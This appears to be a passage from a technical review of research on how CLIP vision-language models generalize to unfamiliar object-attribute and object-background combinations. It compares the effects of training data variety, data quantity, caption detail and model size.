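Larger CLIP models and models trained on curated data did better on several of the earlier tests, but comparing released models can't show why, because larger models are usually also trained on more images, often from a different source. In controlled training experiments, which separate these influences, variety has mostly mattered more than quantity. A model handles an unusual combination better if its training images show many objects in many forms, while more images of the usual combinations add little. Most of these experiments varied drawing styles, colours or simple shapes, so applying their results to knitted backpacks involves some guesswork.

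### Parameters, images and combinations

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. The size of its training set is the number of image-caption pairs. Variety is harder to count, but for attribute shifts it means the number of different combinations of object and attribute that the images show. With 100 objects and 100 materials, there are 10,000 possible combinations. A million photographs might cover 500 or 5,000 of them, and a second million from the same source would mostly repeat the same ones. The 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested on COVAR differ in model size, training set size and variety.

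Even very large web datasets cover few of the possible noun-adjective pairs. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M captions. Most pairs never appeared, and even plausible ones such as "melted apple" were rare or missing. Captions omit many details, so the images are probably more varied than this suggests.

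### More images, same model

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 design but different training images. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. LAION-200M is LAION-400M without duplicates and near-duplicates.

| Training images | Number, millions | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 400 | 63.4 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 31.4 | 44.1 |
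| LAION-400M | 413 | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 43.9 |
| LAION-200M | 200 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 72.6 | 21.7 | 44.8 |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 201 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| The same, closest matches removed | 189 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Removing duplicates halved the collection but lowered accuracy by less than one point on every test set except ObjectNet, where accuracy rose slightly. The source of the images mattered more. OpenAI's collection and LAION-400M are about the same size, but the OpenAI model was seven points worse on sketches and ten points better on ImageNet-A than the model trained on LAION-400M. Adding just over a million ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet by more than six points but did not improve it on ObjectNet.

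The researchers also trained a model on 100 million images, and it performed about as well as the one trained on 200 million. This is weaker evidence that quantity is unimportant, because they chose the 100 million images for their similarity to the test sets.

The last row of the table comes from their main experiment. CLIP might do well on sketches simply because the web contains near-copies of the test sketches. To check, the researchers gave each test image $t$ a limit, which was its similarity to the closest picture in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every web image $x$ that exceeded the limit:

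$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two image vectors from another CLIP model. After this, the web collection contained no images closer to the test images than those in ImageNet. Applying the rule only to the sketches removed 8.3 million images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. So near-copies explain a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches, and something else in the data explains the rest.

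CLIP's remaining accuracy probably came from other sketches in the training data. The rule deleted close matches for a sketch of a dog, for example, but left sketches of other animals and objects. When a later study by some of the same researchers kept only natural photographs, CLIP's accuracy dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

### Four training mixtures

CLIP might combine what it learned from photographs of dogs with what it learned from sketches of cats to recognize sketches of dogs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training their own CLIP models on four mixtures of roughly equal size. They started with captioned photographs of all the classes and added pictures in up to five other styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw", or very simple line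 drawings). They tested every model on the same classes in one style, and no mixture contained those classes in that style.

The table shows accuracy on sketches, in per cent. The last column shows the results after the researchers replaced the sketches in the training data with sketches of objects that weren't among the answer options.

| Training mixture | Accuracy | With sketches of other objects |
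|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | – |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 | – |
| Photographs and sketches of some classes | 19.2 | 27.1 |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of some classes | 28.1 | 36.9 |
| As above, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 | – |

Training on the four other styles, without any sketches, raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points. Training set size and model design stayed about the same, so the variety of styles is the likely cause. The researchers found the same pattern with other collections of photographs, other image encoders and a different contrastive loss. When they added the styles one by one, some helped a lot and others slightly lowered accuracy, so variety helps most when the new images have something in common with the test images.

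Training on sketches of some classes slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the others. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of a few classes, so the model could treat the sketch style as evidence for those classes. Replacing these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the answer options raised accuracy by about eight points, which fits this explanation. But the replacements came from another collection with a different range of objects, which may account for some of the gain.

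The same could easily happen with materials. Most knitted things in web photographs are presumably hats, scarves and jumpers, so a CLIP model may learn to treat knitted stitches as evidence of clothing. More photographs of scarves would strengthen the link. Photographs of knitted teapots and cars should weaken it, even if there are no knitted backpacks among them. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with materials, and the results for drawing styles may not carry over, because a drawing style changes a picture much more thoroughly than a new surface does.

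### When the model fails to combine

The best mixture without sketches of the tested classes reached 36.9%, which closes about 70% of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of those classes. The same kind of training failed almost completely on quickdraw images. The model correctly named 50.7% of them when it had seen the class in that style, but only 1.7% when it had seen the class only in other styles.

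Half of the captions mentioned the style, so the researchers first suspected that the model had grouped quickdraw images separately. They retrained it with captions that never mentioned the style. The final image vectors for quickdraw images moved closer to those for other pictures of the same class, but accuracy on unseen classes still fell to 0.7%.

Kempf and colleagues also looked at the layers before the final vectors. For each class and style, they identified the neurons that most influenced the answer and the connections between them. Quickdraw images shared fewer of these neurons and connections with other styles than the other styles shared among themselves. If a model processes quickdraw images separately, that processing would work for the quickdraw classes it was trained on and fail for the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether the low overlap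 causes the failure. The drawings might look so different from the other pictures that the model could share little between them in any case.

### How few combinations could be enough

Uselis and colleagues varied the quantity and variety of training data separately, using simple generated pictures. In each experiment, a network had to identify two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property had $n$ possible values, so there were $n^2$ possible pairs. During training, each value appeared in only $k$ of its pairs, and the test used the remaining pairs. With four colours, four shapes and $k = 2$, the network trains on 8 of the 16 pairs. Showing each of these 8 pairs in 8 positions and 12 rotations produces 768 pictures without adding a new pair.

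Accuracy on new pairs improved with more property values and more training pairs, but not with more pictures of the same pairs. When the training data had little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With more variety, their internal features separated the training pairs but didn't combine in a simple way. The vector for a pair became roughly the sum of one vector for each property only when variety was high.

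That last structure is very efficient. If $u$ stands for the vector of a pair, and the vectors really are sums, then

$$u_{\text{knitted backpack}} = u_{\text{knitted cushion}} - u_{\text{leather cushion}} + u_{\text{leather backpack}}$$

If a model represents an object and its material as parts that add together, it can work out a knitted backpack from a knitted cushion, a leather backpack and a leather cushion. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels out the cushion and the leather, which leaves the knitted surface and the backpack. Uselis and colleagues proved that, under this condition, seeing each object and each material in two combinations is enough to recognise all the others. For 100 objects and 100 materials, 200 pairs would cover all 10,000, provided that the pairs link all the objects and materials together.

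Real materials fit this picture less well than colours do, because wool changes a backpack's shape more than a cushion's. The researchers also tested released models, including CLIP ViT-L/14, by training small classifiers on their features with some pairs left out. Accuracy on the missing pairs was better than chance but far from perfect, which suggests that CLIP has only partly learned this structure. The method favoured the models, because the researchers used the test pairs to choose the best version of each classifier.

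CLIP does rather well when the properties are very simple. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) rendered cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones in eight colours and asked for both the colour and the shape. They fine-tuned CLIP on some colour-shape pairs, with only 20 to 40 pictures of each. It then scored 95.6% on new pictures of those pairs and 91.2% on pairs left out of the fine-tuning. ViLT, a model that processes images and text together, fell from 94.7% to 77.2%. But CLIP's web training data probably already included red cubes and cyan cones, so the left-out pairs weren't completely new to it, unlike those Uselis and colleagues tested their networks on.

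### How often each object appears

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) searched a CLIP model's training set to identify combinations of objects it hadn't seen. They counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program found it in the picture. They then took photographs of everyday scenes from two standard test sets and kept those whose objects had all appeared in training, but never all together.

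The task was retrieval, which means finding the right photograph for a caption or the right caption for a photograph. The models scored almost as well on the new combinations as on familiar ones. Their success also depended on how often each object had appeared separately. For a photograph with objects $o_1, \dots, o_n$, which appeared $f(o_1), \dots, f(o_n)$ times in training, the researchers used the geometric mean:

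$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

The model retrieved the right item more often when this average was higher. This held for several encoder designs and for training sets of 3 million to 400 million images, including one made of synthetic images.

A geometric mean depends heavily on the rarest object. If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, their geometric mean is 10,000. Raising it tenfold takes either 9,900 more images of the rare object or 99 million more of the common one. Models will therefore improve slowly on rare objects if their training sets grow by adding whatever is most common on the web. Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects appear, which could improve a model without a larger training set.

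Some of their combinations were less new than the rule implies. A photograph with six objects counts as a new combination even if the model has seen every pair of them together many times. When the task was to find the caption for a photograph, 89% to 98% of the photographs counted as new, largely because captions often omit background objects. A model can also retrieve the right photograph by recognising one distinctive object and ignoring the rest.

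The study covers only combinations of objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the relation to extend to attributes, backgrounds and textures in pictures of a single object, but they didn't test this, partly because image-tagging programs can't identify such properties reliably. If they are right, CLIP's accuracy on a knitted backpack depends on how many backpacks and knitted things it has seen, and is limited by the rarer of the two.

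ImageNet-AO, by Abbasi, Rohban and Baghshah (2024), directly tests pairs of attribute and object. Its images are generated, because real photographs of pairs missing from web data are hard to find. According to Kempf and colleagues, Abbasi and colleagues concluded that CLIP's loss encourages a model to represent attributes and objects separately, which helps with new pairs. As with ImageNet-D, the generator may draw objects in the way CLIP recognises most easily. Comparing models by training set size also can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety, because larger web collections contain more kinds of pair.

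### Why the loss keeps the background, and how captions can help

Some theoretical work explains why more images of the same kind don't remove a spurious correlation. In the CounterAnimal paper, Wang and colleagues proved how contrastive training can keep a background feature. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2024) argued that detailed captions help remove it. The calculation below is simpler than either paper's proof and shows how both can be right.

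With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible encoders, the contrastive loss is lowest when the similarity between image $x$ and caption $c$ is

$$\frac{v \cdot t}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)} + \text{constant}$$

An image should be close to a caption if it is much more common among pictures with that caption than among pictures in general.

Now suppose that each photograph shows an animal with appearance $s$ in a scene $b$, that the scene doesn't affect how the animal looks, and that captions name only the animal. When the model chooses between "camel" and "cow", the ratio of the two probabilities is

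$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{camel})}{p(x \mid \text{cow})} = \frac{p(s \mid \text{camel})}{p(s \mid \text{cow})} \times \frac{p(b \mid \text{camel})}{p(b \mid \text{cow})}$$

The second fraction is the contribution of the background. If 90% of camels stand on sand and 90% of cows on grass, a grassy scene divides the odds of "camel" by nine. The table shows the probability that the model labels a camel on grass correctly. In a clear view, the animal's appearance is 20 times as likely for a camel as for a cow, and in a poor view it is 4 times as likely. (The numbers are invented.)

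| Training data | Clear view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of camels on sand, 90% of cows on grass | 69% | 31% |
| 60% of camels on sand, 60% of cows on grass | 93% | 73% |
| Half of each animal in each scene | 95% | 80% |

Doubling the number of photographs without changing the proportions leaves every figure in the table the same. The model would only learn the 90% more precisely. Adding photographs of camels on grass changes the result a lot. The background also causes more errors when the animal is hard to see, which matches the COVAR result that CLIP made more background-driven errors when the object was small. An unfamiliar material could have the same effect, because a knitted camel looks less like a camel, so the model relies more on the background.

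If every caption instead names both the animal and the scene, then $p(x \mid \text{camel, grass}) = p(s \mid \text{camel})\, p(b \mid \text{grass})$. When the model compares "a camel on grass" with "a cow on grass", the factor $p(b \mid \text{grass})$ is the same for both and cancels out. The camel in the poor view now gets a probability of 80%, even if 90% of the camels in training stood on sand.

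Users usually write only "a photo of a camel", though. If the text encoder represents a caption as the sum of an animal part and a scene part, a prompt that omits the scene is still compared with images by the animal alone. But if training also included many short captions, the best vector for "a camel" is again one that matches sand as well as camels. The training images must also show some camels away from sand, because otherwise even perfect captions can't show which part of the picture the word "camel" refers to.

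The pessimistic conclusion applies when captions leave out the scene and the correlation is strong. The optimistic one requires captions that describe the scene, exceptions to the usual pairing, and a text encoder that treats the parts of a caption separately. Some web captions describe the scene and others don't. For example, a seller who writes "new backpack, great condition" leaves out the nylon and the kitchen table in the photo.

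*From What to How* reduced a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue without using any new images. The researchers first trained a simple classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the features of a CLIP model for skin photographs. The classifier learned to associate a red tint with harmless skin, and its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9% when the researchers added red to the test pictures. They then trained another classifier on the same features, after shifting each feature vector by a random amount along the direction that represents redness. Adding red to the test pictures lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. The method requires researchers to identify the misleading cue first.

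### Language supervision

Captions may give CLIP an advantage over classifiers trained on plain labels, but the evidence is mixed. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images and found that captions mattered little. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixture as their CLIP models. The classifiers also benefited from more styles, but the CLIP models still did better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason, though they didn't compare rich captions with plain ones. Many of their captions were templates such as "an image of a dog", which contain little more information than a label.

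*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* studies a weaker form of language supervision. Its models are ordinary classifiers, mostly small ones, trained on labelled images without captions. The researchers tried two ways of adding knowledge from a language model whose weights they kept fixed.

In explicit guidance, the language model turns a description of each class into a vector. The training program then rewards the classifier if two images are similar to each other whenever their class descriptions are. For a batch of $N$ images, it adds this term to the usual loss:

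$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2$$

$S_v$ is the table of similarities between the images' features, and $S_l$ is the corresponding table for the descriptions. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a block taken from the language model before classification, and uses no descriptions.

Both methods made classifiers more accurate on repainted images and more likely to choose by shape than before on images where shape and texture conflict. Part of the improvement from explicit guidance may come from a better classifier overall, since accuracy on the collection's ordinary pictures rose from 58.7% to 65.6%. Implicit guidance raised that accuracy only to 60.0%, so overall improvement is a less convincing explanation for its results. However, implicit guidance also adds layers and uses a different training algorithm, and either could affect the result.

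The study also tested backgrounds. The researchers trained classifiers on a version of Waterbirds that pairs waterbirds with water and landbirds with land. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Bird and background | Labels only | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Landbird on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
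| Waterbird on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

The researchers emphasise that implicit guidance raised accuracy for waterbirds on land by more than 60% in relative terms. But accuracy for waterbirds on water also rose, so moving the bird from water to land still lowered accuracy by 65 to 67 points, compared with 64 without guidance. For landbirds, guidance reduced the accuracy drop by only four or five points. Even the best score for waterbirds on land was far below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's CLIP scored 70.1% on such pictures without training on the task, although this also means it was not trained on the skewed dataset.

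The calculation with camels and cows suggests why this kind of guidance helps so little with backgrounds. Every image of a class shares the same class description, so the description can't identify images with unusual backgrounds the way a detailed caption can. The guidance may help more with texture because descriptions capture how classes relate to each other, and classes with similar surfaces often have very different descriptions.

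### Model size with the data held fixed

Larger CLIP models usually made fewer errors on edited and sorted photographs, but it was less clear that they relied less on the background. On CounterAnimal, for example, models of all sizes made nearly twice as many errors on the hard backgrounds as on the easy ones. *From What to How* offers more direct evidence by looking for misleading cues inside the models.

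Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks CLIP's image vector into thousands of components, many of which respond to something recognisable. For each class, they measured how much each component normally contributes to the similarity between the class name and pictures of that class. They then looked at pictures of other things that scored high for the class, flagged any component that contributed far more than usual, and inspected the pictures. Of the 232 failures they collected, 57 involved spurious correlations. Most of the rest came from ambiguous names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

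Larger models were better at telling real pictures of a class from these misleading ones. They were also better at separating the class from unrelated pictures, so some of the improvement is probably a general gain in accuracy. More detailed class descriptions helped with ambiguous names but made no difference to spurious correlations.

The largest model, a ViT-H/14, had a different training set from the others, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of size. The fairest comparison in the study is between the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-L/14, which were trained on the same images. Even this comparison favors the larger model, because the researchers selected pictures that the ViT-B/16 got wrong. Another model of the same size would probably have gotten some of them right.
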